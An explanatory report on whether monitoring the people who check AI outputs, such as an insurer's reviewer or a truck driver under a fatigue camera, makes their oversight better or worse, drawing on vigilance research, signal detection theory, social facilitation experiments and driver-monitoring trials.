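# Does surveilling the human overseer of an AI improve oversight or degrade it?

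## What is surveillance of an AI's human overseer, and how would we know that it helped?

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) systems often employ people to check their output. Suppose a woman does this job at an insurer, where an AI system drafts replies to customers' claims. She reads about 400 drafts a day and approves, changes or rejects each one. About one draft in fifty has a fault that matters, such as a wrong sum or a refusal that the policy does not support. A camera on her monitor tracks her gaze, and her supervisor gets an alert when she looks away from the text for too long.

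Her employer has a reason for the camera, since people who watch for rare faults tend to miss more of them as time passes, and people who work with a reliable machine tend to stop checking it. The camera might keep her reading. It might also teach her to look at the screen while thinking about something else, or to reject drafts she would otherwise have passed, because a needless rejection is easier to defend than a miss. She might come to resent the job and leave. Some drivers, train crews, pilots and air traffic controllers already work under monitoring, and psychologists have studied sustained attention in laboratories since the 1940s, but evidence from those settings may not apply to her.

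### The overseer's job

An overseer is a person whose job is to notice and correct an AI system's faults, either while the system runs or before anyone uses its output. The safety driver in a self-driving car is an overseer, and so is the insurer's employee. The employee is also a reviewer, which is an overseer who checks individual AI outputs and approves, rejects or changes them. Some of these jobs exist because of laws such as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires people to oversee AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

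The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warned that merely including a human is unlikely to stop a system from producing wrongful or harmful outcomes. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give a fuller account of what oversight requires in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when a risk calls for it. They consider oversight effective if it makes harms from the system less likely or less severe.

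Oversight can do this in three ways, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. In error detection, a person finds bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, a person overrides wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone so reliably that the person and machine together do better than either would alone. A reviewer's daily work is error detection, but an employer who also cares about needless rejections wants synergy.

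Gaube and colleagues then list the conditions that must be met. The overseer must have the right information, notice the relevant cues in it and interpret them correctly. She must also have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and some action must be feasible at that moment. A gaze camera is mostly relevant to whether she notices the cues. If the insurer's drafts reach the reviewer without the policy documents, she can read every word and still have no way to spot an unjustified refusal.

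Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, arrive at a similar list by way of moral philosophy. On their account an overseer is effective if she meets four conditions:

- causal power: she can change what the system does or what follows from it;
- epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it;
- self-control: she can decide on a course of action and carry it through;
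- fitting intentions: she wants to do the job properly.

Their example of lost self-control is a person who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander. Attention cameras address this problem. Surveillance may also affect the overseer's intentions, since people who expect questions about their work have a reason to do it well. It doesn't give the overseer any new power or knowledge.

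Surveillance could also worsen the overseer's intentions. Sterz and colleagues hypothesize that accountability, an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct, may make overseers more attentive but also more stressed, and may discourage overrides. Someone who has to file a report after each override may let an output stand if she doubts that she could explain overriding it well. If they are right, the effect depends heavily on which decisions overseers must explain. A reviewer has a reason to reject more drafts if her supervisor asks about missed faults, and to approve more if her supervisor asks about rejections, regardless of the drafts' quality.

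### Why attention fails

The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's detection of rare signals as their time on watch grows. Norman Mackworth reported it in 1948, from experiments in which people watched a clock-like dial for an occasional double step of the hand. According to *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate's (2025) history of the research, Mackworth found a robust decline after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. This casts doubt on the idea that a camera would help by constantly reminding overseers to pay attention. However, a camera may also affect people through the consequences attached to it, and experiments on being watched test its effect more directly.

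*Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, a review by Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues (2019), cites a study in which detection fell by 15% within 30 minutes of a monotonous task. Such work is also harder than it looks. In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) had 64 students play quality inspectors for 50 minutes. Images of parts appeared 20 times a minute, and one part in twenty was damaged. Detections fell over the session. The students rated the mental workload near the top of the scale, far above the ratings other students gave to sorting cards, and they reported more distress. An employer who adds a camera to such a job is monitoring people who are already under strain.

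Most of these experiments tested perception, such as whether people could tell that a dot was out of place or that one flash was brighter than another. A reviewer reads and judges, and the evidence on tasks of judgement is much less consistent. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley designed an experiment in which eyesight would not limit performance. Online participants saw sets of four three-digit numbers, 40 sets a minute for 12 minutes, and pressed a key when the numbers suggested malicious activity on a computer network. The numbers averaged 490 for normal activity and 510 for malicious activity, with enough scatter that the two overlapped. Among the 180 people in the analysis, the detection rate was about the same in the last four minutes as in the first four.

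The researchers fitted a model in which participants either judge the numbers or lapse, answering without regard to them. The estimated lapse rate rose from about 5% of trials to about 7%. But participants also got slightly better at estimating the averages, perhaps through practice, and the two small changes largely cancelled out. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, tested 99 young adults on a visual task and found more lapses, a poorer ability to tell signals from non-signals, and a growing reluctance to report a signal at all.

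Using judgement does not always protect people from a decline in detection over time. Gyles and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Claypoole and colleagues, also with digits and mental arithmetic, in which detection dropped by roughly 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six. Signals made up at most 2% of the items in that experiment and 20% in the task Gyles and colleagues used, and they suspect that this difference matters. An older study found that detection fell over time under a simple rule and rose under a more complicated one. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions, which Klein and Feltmate summarise, found that the loss of sensitivity depended jointly on the pace of the task, the kind of comparison it required and whether the material was sensory or symbolic.

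As in the 2019 experiment, faults are rare in the drafts the insurer's reviewer checks, at one in fifty, but she works at a slower pace. At 400 drafts in an eight-hour day, she sees a new one every 72 seconds, and she can slow down when a draft looks odd. None of these experiments closely resembles her job, so we can plausibly infer a decrement in her work, but we don't know how large it would be.

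Automation bias is a separate problem, and for a reviewer it may be the bigger one. It means accepting a machine's output without adequate checking, or missing what the machine fails to flag. Sterz and colleagues quote a standard description, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias is most likely when the system is reliable, because it is then rational to focus on other things. The insurer's reviewer, for example, could approve every draft unread and be right 98% of the time. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit of not checking becomes what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness".

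The difference between fatigue and automation bias matters for surveillance because they call for different remedies. A break should help someone who has been reading for too long. It will do little for someone who has learned from experience that the drafts are fine and may approve even the first one on Monday morning without checking it. Employers can make this habit worse. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward the rapid acceptance of AI outputs. An employer who sets such a target and then installs a camera to check that overseers are careful is still rewarding them for speed.

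### What an employer can watch

"Surveillance" covers arrangements that have little in common except that someone collects data about a worker. Workplace researchers use the umbrella term electronic performance monitoring for observing and recording work by technical means. For overseers, it helps to ask four things about any such arrangement.

Forms of surveillance differ in what they measure. Attention surveillance, such as the gaze camera, measures signs of a worker's attention: gaze, eyelid closure, hand position, or responses to prompts. Activity monitoring records what the worker does, such as hours, keystrokes, time per item, or the rate of overrides. An employer can also track outcomes, for instance by counting the faults that customers later find in drafts the reviewer approved. In a planted-error test, the employer inserts a known fault into the normal flow of work to see whether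 the reviewer catches it.

Some of these measures are much better evidence than others of what the employer wants to know, and gaze is weak evidence. Klein and Feltmate note that an observer can stop attending by looking away or by thinking about something else, and that both reduce detections. A gaze tracker picks up only the looking away. Time per item has a similar weakness, since a slow approval may reflect careful review or a break. The employer cares about later outcomes, but these take time to appear, and many faults never come to light because no customer complains. Planted errors have a right answer known in advance, but they test only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

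Surveillance data may go to the reviewer alone, her supervisor, a safety team with no say over her pay, or the client of an outsourcing firm. A tone that sounds when the reviewer's eyes drift is a tool for her if only she hears it, but it becomes a record of her attention if it also goes to her supervisor.

How surveillance might help depends on when people see the results. A live alert can bring an overseer's attention back before a faulty draft goes out. A monthly report comes too late for that draft, but it may show that the whole team misses more errors after three o'clock, which would point to the length of the shift rather than any one person.

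A bad reading might lead to a rest break, coaching, a change in the software, a smaller bonus or dismissal. The last two give a worker the strongest reason to look attentive and to satisfy the measure in the easiest way.

The same camera can therefore be part of two very different systems. One system prompts the reviewer and deletes the recording at the end of her shift, while the other uses the recording to rank reviewers, and the ranking is used to decide who keeps their job. A study that finds benefit or harm in one system is weak evidence about the other.

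### Better judgement or quicker flagging

If the insurer switches the camera on and the reviewer starts to catch more faults, surveillance still may not have helped. The reason comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people decide under uncertainty. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs, and Gaube and colleagues build it into their framework.

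Each output is either faulty or sound, and the reviewer either flags it or passes it. Flagging a faulty output is a hit, and passing it is a miss. Flagging a sound output is a false alarm, and passing it is a correct rejection, because the reviewer correctly rejects the idea that something is wrong.

As she reads, the reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each draft is. Faulty drafts look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap: some sound drafts look odd and some faulty ones look fine. She flags a draft when its suspiciousness passes some cutoff. Two quantities then describe her performance. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread, and it measures how well she tells faulty drafts from sound ones. The response criterion, written c, is the position of her cutoff, and it measures how much evidence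 she needs before she flags anything. In the standard version of the theory, where both groups follow bell curves of equal width,

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. A c of zero puts the cutoff halfway between the two averages, and a positive c means that she is reluctant to flag.

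Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are faulty. Unwatched, she catches 60% of the faults and wrongly flags 5% of the sound outputs. Since z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.05) is −1.64, her d′ is about 1.90. Under surveillance she catches 75% of the faults. Whether she has become better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones depends on her false-alarm rate under surveillance, which the employer may not have thought to collect.

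| | Faults caught, of 20 | Sound outputs stopped, of 980 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwatched | 12 | 49 | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| Watched, false alarms stay at 5% | 15 | 49 | 2.32 | 0.49 |
| Watched, false alarms rise to about 11% | 15 | about 108 | 1.90 | 0.27 |

If false alarms stay at 5%, d′ has risen to about 2.32, and she has become better at telling faulty drafts from sound ones. (Her c also falls, but only because c is measured from the midpoint between the two groups, which has moved.) If false alarms have risen to about 11%, her d′ is unchanged and she has only become quicker to flag. She then catches 3 more faults but stops about 59 more sound drafts, and only one flag in eight is justified, down from one in five.

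Vigilance research has the same ambiguity. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, complain that many studies report only the detection rate, which falls both when people lose sensitivity and when they become more reluctant to respond. These two causes are especially hard to tell apart when false alarms are already close to zero, because greater reluctance can't reduce them much further and so looks like a loss of sensitivity. Reviewers who hardly ever reject anything will produce data with this problem.

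The third possibility, presumably the one the camera's buyers have in mind, is that the camera makes the reviewer read drafts she would otherwise pass unread. Suppose that, when unwatched, she passes one draft in five without reading it, and that when she does read, she catches 75% of faults and wrongly flags 6.25% of sound drafts. Her overall unwatched rates are then the 60% and 5% in the table. If the camera gets her to read every draft, she catches 15 faults and stops about 61 sound drafts, only 12 more sound drafts than before. Closer attention can therefore raise false alarms a little, so a small rise doesn't prove that surveillance has failed. The simple formulas describe this case poorly because they assume that she weighs the evidence every time, which is why Gyles and colleagues used a richer model.

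Quicker flagging can also be useful. The insurer stops about 20 extra sound drafts for each extra fault caught, so the change is worthwhile if a missed fault does more harm than about 20 needless rechecks. A wrongly refused medical claim may well do that much harm. The change would then count as more effective oversight in the framework of Gaube and colleagues, where effectiveness means less harm. But an employer who wants a lower cutoff can get one more cheaply, without a camera, by telling reviewers to flag anything doubtful. Skinner and Giesbrecht list task instructions and rewards among the things that shift people's criteria.

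To find out which of these has happened, the insurer has to know how many faults the reviewer missed, which it cannot learn from her decisions alone. Someone has to recheck a sample of the drafts she passed, or plant a known number of faults. The insurer also needs a comparison with unwatched work on similar drafts, and it needs a large sample, because a reviewer whose true detection rate is still 60% will catch 15 or more of 20 faults about one time in eight by luck. To have an 80% chance of confirming a real rise from 60% to 75%, at the usual 5% level of significance, the insurer would need about 150 faults in each condition. If one draft in fifty has a fault, that means about 7,600 drafts per condition, or 19 working days with the camera on and another 19 with it off.

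## Does being watched keep people alert in experiments?

Laboratory experiments can test the basic argument for the camera, that people pay closer attention when someone may judge their work. The experimenter decides which items are signals and can therefore count every miss, which the insurer can't do with its reviewer's drafts. On short, simple tasks, people often do perform better when watched. But the size of the gain varies widely, and the results often leave open whether people got better at telling signals from other items or only changed how readily they reported one.

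### Why an audience might help or hurt

Psychologists call any change in performance that comes from the presence of other people "social facilitation", even when performance gets worse. The research goes back to 1898, when Norman Triplett reported that cyclists rode faster against rivals than alone. According to *Peer Presence Effects on Eye Movements and Attentional Performance*, Robert Zajonc later established that an audience helps with well-learned responses and interferes with new ones. *Influence of Coactors on Saccadic and Manual Responses* reports that Bond and Titus pooled 241 studies in 1983 and found that the presence of others speeds up simple tasks and slows down complex ones.

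Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Zajonc's explanation, which *Covert neural and autonomic signatures of shared perception* outlines, was that the presence of other people makes us more alert, and this arousal strengthens whichever response comes most readily. That response is usually right on an easy task but often wrong on an unfamiliar one. If arousal is the only cause, a colleague at the next desk should affect the insurer's reviewer about as much as her supervisor does.

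A second explanation is fear of evaluation. Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, describes a newer variant called the "mere effort" account, in which people who expect to be judged try harder because they want to do well. If they recognise that their first reaction is wrong, and have time, they correct it. On either version, a camera should work only while the reviewer believes that someone will watch the recording and judge her.

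The third explanation is distraction. A person who keeps checking on the observer has less attention left for the work, and Robert Baron argued that this conflict narrows people's focus. *An EEG-Based Investigation of the Effect of Perceived Observation on Visual Memory* explains that a narrow focus helps on a simple task by shutting out irrelevant information. On a complex task, it may also shut out information the person needs. If so, the reviewer would do worse on the difficult drafts, where the insurer most needs her judgement.

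It's hard to say in advance whether being watched would help or hurt her performance. After a few months she has read thousands of drafts, so she is well practised. But to spot an unjustified refusal she has to compare the draft with the terms of a policy, which isn't simple even for someone who does it every day.

### Supervisors, observers and rare signals

The largest reported benefit comes from US Army research. *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) describes experiments at Fort Bliss, Texas, in which National Guard trainees sat in soundproof booths and watched a ring of 20 lamps light up in turn. In the experiment on supervision, a lamp failed to light about once every five minutes, and the trainee had to press a button each time. The session lasted 135 minutes without a scheduled break. Twenty trainees worked unsupervised.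 Another 20 knew that a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant would visit occasionally, and each received about four visits. The visitor stayed until at least one lamp had failed, and pointed out any failure the trainee missed.

Detection declined in both groups, but the supervised trainees did better throughout. By the last period they were ahead by about 46 percentage points, and overall they missed just over a third as many signals as the other group. The visitor's rank made no significant difference.

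Some of this gap may have causes other than being watched. The visits broke up a monotonous session, and the experimenters had told the unsupervised trainees to make themselves comfortable and do anything that didn't interfere with the task. The visits also gave trainees feedback, but this probably explains little, because detection did not improve significantly in a separate experiment where Bergum and Lehr used lights to show trainees each hit and miss. Interruption is a more serious alternative explanation, since in another of their experiments ten-minute breaks kept detection almost constant over three half-hour watches. Bergum and Lehr favoured motivation as the explanation, and suggested that a supervisor worked better than a companion because a supervisor was more threatening. They analysed only correct detections, so nobody can calculate d′ or c from the results.

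More recent experiments suggest a smaller and different benefit. In *Examining Social Facilitation In Vigilance*, Claypoole and Szalma (2017) found that people made fewer false alarms and responded faster when a supervisory figure was present. *The Vigilance Decrement and Social Facilitation*, a conference poster on what appears to be the same experiment, reports a sample of 42 undergraduates and a 24-minute task.

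Fewer false alarms may reflect either greater sensitivity or greater reluctance to respond. Suppose the reviewer's false-alarm rate falls from 5% when unwatched to 3% when watched. If she still catches 60% of faults, her sensitivity (d′) has risen from 1.90 to about 2.13. If she now catches only 51%, her d′ is unchanged and she has only become more reluctant to flag. An experiment with a few dozen people and a small number of signals each could easily fail to detect that nine-point drop in hits. Even if her sensitivity did rise, being watched reduced her needless flags, whereas the insurer bought its camera mainly to reduce misses.

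In a larger experiment, Claypoole and Szalma (2018), in *Facilitating Sustained Attention*, tried to separate the effect of being evaluated from the effect of having someone present. They gave 132 people a 24-minute vigilance task that depended more on thinking than on eyesight. Participants made significantly fewer false alarms with an evaluating observer than they did alone, but the mere presence of another person brought no significant improvement. This fits the evaluation account better than a pure arousal account, and it suggests that a camera would do little if nobody used the recording to assess the reviewer. As in the 2017 experiment, the drop in false alarms doesn't establish that sensitivity rose.

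In *Electronic Performance Monitoring and sustained attention*, the same researchers, Claypoole and Szalma (2019), then extended social facilitation from human observers to technology that records a person's performance, and concluded that this technology can also help. Such monitoring is closer to the insurer's camera than a supervisor in the room is. Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluative social presence can improve vigilance performance*, add in the rest of their title that vigilance "is still hard work and is stressful". But better overall performance doesn't show that sensitivity rose.

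What the observer says may also matter. In a 2024 doctoral experiment at the University of Central Florida, 236 people did a vigilance task alone or in one of seven social conditions. In some of these, an observer or a person doing the same task made supportive or unsupportive remarks. Unsupportive remarks made people more reluctant to report a signal than supportive remarks did (a stricter response criterion). Yet people with an unsupportive observer outperformed those with a silent companion. Supportive remarks made the task feel more effortful. It would be risky for an insurer to favour harsh supervisors because of this result, since reviewers who are reluctant to flag faults will miss more of them unless they also get better at recognising them.

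A companion who does not watch the worker might bring some of the same benefits. Claypoole and Szalma (2018), in *Independent Coactors May Improve Performance And Lower Workload*, studied people who did a vigilance task alongside someone doing the same task independently, and suggested the arrangement to employers as cheap and easy. The Fort Bliss experiments give this idea only weak support. Trainees who worked side by side, and could talk about anything except the signals, did not detect significantly more signals than trainees who worked alone. But partners tended to perform similarly, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.77 in two experiments, so a careless partner may have as much influence as a careful one.

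### A camera and a search for rare targets

Miyazaki's experiment is the closest of these to the insurer's plan, since it used real cameras and targets as rare as the reviewer's faults. It also reported both d′ and c. One hundred students searched cluttered images of toys, fruit, clothing and birds for a tool, such as a hammer or a saw. Each did the task twice, once alone and once with one video camera in front and another behind. The experimenter told them a stranger would later analyse the recording. A tool appeared in 2%, 10% or 50% of the images, depending on the block, and after every answer the screen showed whether it was correct.

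| Images with a tool | Tools missed, no camera | Tools missed, camera | d′, no camera → camera | c, no camera → camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33.4% | 30.7% | 3.45 → 3.54 | 1.24 → 1.19 |
| 10% | 19.0% | 16.5% | 3.40 → 3.49 | 0.76 → 0.70 |
| 50% | 6.3% | 6.0% | 3.63 → 3.71 | 0.19 → 0.17 |

The cameras reduced misses only slightly, by 2.7 percentage points. The reviewer sees about eight faulty drafts a day, so the same improvement would give the insurer one extra catch about every five working days. Among students without a camera, the miss rate was 14 percentage points lower when tools appeared in 10% of images instead of 2%, a difference more than five times the effect of the cameras.

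Miyazaki concluded that the cameras had changed the response criterion (c) but not sensitivity (d′). The data support this only weakly. The change in c was statistically significant (p = 0.035) and the change in d′ narrowly missed significance (p = 0.068), but both were in the direction of better detection. When tools were rare, each student saw only ten per session and raised about one false alarm or fewer. The estimates of d′ and c for rare targets therefore depend on only a few errors per person, a version of the problem with near-zero false alarms that Skinner and Giesbrecht describe. A small gain in sensitivity is quite possible. Response times didn't change, so there is no sign that the students searched longer.

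Observers reduced false alarms in Claypoole and Szalma's experiments, while cameras reduced misses in Miyazaki's. One possible reason for the difference is that people under observation try to avoid whichever error they think they are making. Miyazaki's students mostly made misses, and the screen showed them each one. Someone working beside an observer without feedback may worry more about pressing the key for no reason, since the observer can see it. Nobody has tested this explanation across the two kinds of task. If it is right, the camera's effect on the reviewer would depend on which of her mistakes she expects her supervisor to notice.

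### Tasks that take more thought

The evidence that observation hurts performance comes mostly from harder tasks. In 1993 John Aiello and Carol Svec extended the social facilitation framework to computer monitoring and found that monitoring impaired people's performance on a complex task. Aiello and Kolb (1995), in *Electronic Performance Monitoring and Social Context*, then had people enter data with and without electronic monitoring. Highly skilled participants keyed more entries when monitored, and less skilled participants keyed fewer. This fits the prediction of Zajonc's theory and suggests that monitoring could hurt new reviewers in particular. But Aiello and Kolb measured how many entries people keyed, not whether they could tell a good entry from a bad one.

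Other data-entry results are more mixed. For *Monitoring and Performance*, Griffith (1993) hired 42 women for a simple data-entry job and assigned them to work alone, under computer monitoring or with a supervisor in the room. Computer monitoring brought no significant gain, but with about 14 women per group, the study was likely to detect only a very large effect. The supervisor's presence raised performance while she was actively monitoring, but at other times the women in this group did slightly worse than those who worked alone. Measuring only the periods of active monitoring would therefore have overstated the benefit.

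In inspection tasks, the evidence is mixed on whether difficulty changes the effect of being watched. Yu and Wu (2015), in *Working alone or in the presence of others*, had 20 men search simulated baggage X-rays, both alone and with an audience. The audience sped up simple searches and slowed complex ones, but had no effect on accuracy. There was no sign that sensitivity changed, although a study of 20 people could miss a modest effect.

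Claypoole tested the role of difficulty more directly in a 2018 doctoral dissertation, *Understanding Human Performance and Social Presence*. The first of its three experiments established an easier and a harder version of a vigilance task by varying how fast the items came. The last combined both versions with several kinds of social presence, in ten conditions. Several kinds of presence improved performance, but contrary to the theory, task difficulty did not change the effect. This is some reason to doubt that monitoring must backfire on harder work. However, the dissertation varied difficulty only through the speed of the items, which is different from the difficulty of reviewing a draft that requires interpreting a policy.

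Practice may not protect people either. Psychologists at Aix-Marseille University gave 54 students a task in which they had to press one button for a red light and another for a green one, regardless of which side the light appeared on. This is a standard test of executive control, the ability to suppress an automatic response in favour of the right one. The students practised the task 768 times. Two days later they did it again alone, with another student present, or with the experimenter present. Whoever was present watched them about 60% of the time.

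A light on the wrong side slowed the students by 21 milliseconds when they were alone, 23 when another student was there, and 30 when the experimenter was watching. Being watched harmed the students with the best working memory, who had the strongest control when alone and the weakest in front of the experimenter. They also reported more distraction than their peers, but no more anxiety. The psychologists think these students had enough spare capacity to monitor the experimenter as well as the lights, and did so.

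The task doesn't yield a d′ or a c, and a difference of nine milliseconds would be trivial in a job where each draft takes more than a minute. The result still matters because reviewers also have to override a ready response, approval, and because the people whose performance suffered most were presumably the ones an employer would most like to hire. *Look into my eyes* describes a similar result by Buchanan and colleagues, whose participants did worst on cognitive tasks when they and the researcher looked at each other. A camera involves no eye contact, so it may distract people less than a human observer does.

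Even the finding that weaker performers do worse when observed isn't secure. In *The combination of perception of other individuals and exogenous manipulation of arousal*, an experiment on addition, people did best after both sensing an audience and exercising, and those who had been poor at addition improved the most. They did the sums alone afterwards, so the result is an after-effect and may not apply to continuous observation. Still, nobody could safely predict from a reviewer's skill alone whether a camera would help or hurt.

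### From a 24-minute task to a year of review

The insurer's reviewer reads 20 drafts in 24 minutes, and in about two-thirds of such periods none of the drafts has a fault. The laboratory tasks fit as many decisions, and often as many signals, into one sitting as she would meet over hours or days. They also end before participants can get used to the observer. Most participants were students with no reason to fear for their jobs.

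The lack of consequences could bias the results in either direction. If people try harder because they fear evaluation, a supervisor who controls a reviewer's pay should have more effect than a stranger in a laboratory. *Neural substrates of social facilitation effects on incentive-based performance* shows that the benefit can persist when money is involved. With $25 at stake, 20 people succeeded more often at a movement task when they saw live video of people evaluating them. But higher stakes also give people more to worry about, and more reason to make whichever decision is easiest to defend.

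The gains would be less likely to last. The Fort Bliss trainees who earned 20 cents for each detection and lost 20 cents for each miss performed better for 20 minutes, then fell back to the level of unpaid trainees. In the next session, without the money, they did worse than trainees who had never been paid. The benefit of supervision lasted the whole 135 minutes, but those trainees had a senior soldier in the booth about every half hour. The equivalent at the insurer would be a manager who sat down beside the reviewer twice an hour and pointed out what she had missed. A camera that nobody mentions for months is a much weaker treatment, and if the evaluation account is right, its effect should fade as she comes to doubt that anyone is looking.

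Some people may barely notice being watched. *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research*, a meta-analysis, found that 48% of research participants were aware of a camera and 15% changed their behaviour. It also warns that people are more likely to perform for the camera when they know which outcome matters. A reviewer whose supervisor gets an alert when she looks away knows that her gaze is the outcome that matters.

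None of these experiments reproduced automation bias, which is their biggest difference from the reviewer's job. Participants looked for signals themselves, without a machine suggesting answers that were nearly always right. According to the mere effort account, an observer helps people who can recognise and correct their own mistakes. Miyazaki's students learned of each mistake at once, but the reviewer seldom hears about a fault she approved. A camera might make her want to do better without showing her which approvals were wrong.

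These experiments make it reasonable to expect a reviewer to try harder when an employer starts judging her attention, at least at first and on familiar work. They are not enough to predict how many more faults she will catch after six months. The one experiment that used cameras with targets as rare as hers found a gain of less than three percentage points.

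## Do cameras that watch drivers and safety operators prevent accidents?

Trucking companies have kept cameras on their drivers for months or years, so their records can show whether the effects of monitoring last longer than a laboratory session. In the trials, drivers closed their eyes at the wheel less often and took fewer risks when a camera triggered warnings and their employer followed up on them. Most trials did not count crashes, so it is much less certain that the drivers crashed less. The safety operators in self-driving test cars are closer to the insurer's reviewer, since they oversee an AI system. A fatal crash in 2018 shows what can happen when a camera records such an operator and nobody looks at the footage.

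### From a closed eyelid to a phone call

A driver-monitoring camera measures signs of sleepiness or distraction, and the system warns someone when they pass a threshold. Seeing Machines' *The importance of real-time in-cab and external feedback in managing fatigue*, a sales document from a maker of such systems, outlines one that many truck fleets could buy off the shelf. It works in five steps:

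1. A camera on the dashboard films the driver's face under infrared light, which works at night and passes through most sunglasses.
2. Software tracks the eyelids, the pupils and the position of the head. The developers trained it on data from more than 500 drowsy drivers.
3. If the pattern looks like sleepiness, a voice or tone sounds in the cab and the driver's seat vibrates for four seconds.
4. An analyst in a remote operations centre watches a three-second clip and decides whether the alarm was right. To count as a fatigue event, the driver's eyes must have been closed for at least 1.5 seconds.
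5. If the analyst confirms the event, the centre tells the driver's employer. A dispatcher can then call the driver, suggest a break or send someone else to take over.

Other systems track the eyes over a longer period. The National Academies' *Commercial Motor Vehicle Driver Fatigue, Long-Term Health, and Highway Safety* (2016), a review of the research, singles out a measure called PERCLOS, the share of time the eyes are at least 80% closed, excluding blinks. Early PERCLOS cameras worked poorly in reflected sunlight and in dark cabs, and could not tell whether a driver had closed her eyes or turned to check a mirror. Distraction alarms instead use gaze or head position, and sound when the driver has looked away from the road for too long.

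A more sensitive alarm catches more sleepy drivers but also disturbs more drivers who are awake. In the five-step system, the driver hears the alarm before the analyst has checked it, so false alarms reach the driver but not the employer. The National Academies warn that false alarms annoy drivers, reduce their trust in the device and make them less likely to act on the next warning.

### Fatigue alarms in an Australian truck fleet

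The largest improvement comes from an Australian freight company. Researchers at Monash University analysed data that Seeing Machines had collected from 342 of the company's trucks between 2011 and 2015, covering nearly 80 million kilometres of driving. In the first period, the cameras ran silently, and neither the drivers nor the company were alerted to events. In the second, drivers got the alarm and the seat vibration. In the third, the operations centre also told the company.

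| | Silent camera | Alarm to driver | Alarm, and employer told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips with at least one fatigue event | 3.74% | 1.3% | 0.18% |
| Chance of an event in the first three hours | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| Fatigue events per 1,000 hours driven | 56 | 17.9 | 1.3 |
| Fall in events, as the researchers' model estimates it | – | 66.2% | 94.4% |

These effects are much larger than any a camera produced in the laboratory. The alarm can sound only after a driver's eyes have closed, so it can't directly prevent the first event of a trip. Yet the share of trips with any event fell by about two-thirds in the alarm-only period, roughly as much as the total number of events. Most of the fall must therefore have a cause other than the alarm waking drivers. Drivers may have slept more or stopped earlier to avoid setting it off, or something else about the fleet may have changed.

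The second possibility is hard to rule out, because the study had no comparison group. The company was fitting cameras to more trucks over time, and only 16 appear in all three periods. Events fell by 69% and then 97% in those 16, so a change in the mix of trucks probably doesn't explain the result. But the company also ran driver education, tracked its trucks by satellite and had a fatigue management plan, and it may have made other changes to how it managed drivers during those years. The researchers did not know who was driving on any given trip.

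Seeing Machines made the device, paid for the study and ran the centre whose analysts decided which events were real. One of the researchers joined the company as chief scientific officer in 2014. The researchers argue that the company would face legal risks if it under-reported fatigue. That is a fair point, but a count by independent analysts would be more convincing.

The study also counted eye closures rather than crashes. The two are surely related, since the average event in the silent period lasted 2.5 seconds, during which a truck travelled about 37 metres. But a 94% drop in fatigue events does not establish an equal drop in crashes caused by fatigue, let alone in all crashes, which include those where the driver's eyes were open and on the road.

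### Warning lights and coaching

In a US trial with a control group, the results for warnings alone were less impressive. *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) covered 315 vehicles at two companies, one that delivered goods to convenience stores and one that serviced oil and gas sites. Each vehicle had a camera facing the road and another facing the driver. A light in the cab stayed green during safe driving and flashed yellow or red after a harsh manoeuvre, such as hard braking or a swerve.

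The researchers divided the companies' 20 sites into three groups. The first group got the lights alone, then the lights with coaching. The second got the same treatments in reverse order, and the control group got neither. For the coaching, supervisors met drivers privately to review clips of their worst driving that week. To measure the results, the researchers randomly selected one clip per vehicle per day from those triggered by sudden movements. Trained observers checked each clip for about 60 kinds of risky behaviour, including texting, speeding and running stop signs.

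Before any feedback, 10.5% of the clips from the two feedback groups showed seriously risky driving. This fell to 7.5% among drivers who had lights but had not yet had coaching, and to 6.0% with both lights and coaching. The control group's rate also fell, from 12.6% to 9.8%. The improvement over the control group was significant for lights with coaching but not for lights alone.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. In the researchers' statistical model, coaching cut the odds of risky driving by 48% relative to the change in the control group, but the cut calculated from their published raw counts is only about 28%. The model accounts for repeated clips from the same vehicle and may weight the groups differently, but an employer should probably plan on the smaller figure.

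The improvement lasted after the lights and coaching stopped. Seriously risky driving then appeared in 4.8% of clips from the feedback groups and 10.6% of clips from the control group. But the cameras were still recording, and every site still displayed a weekly chart of its drivers' overall safety record, so the results don't show how people would drive once the cameras were gone.

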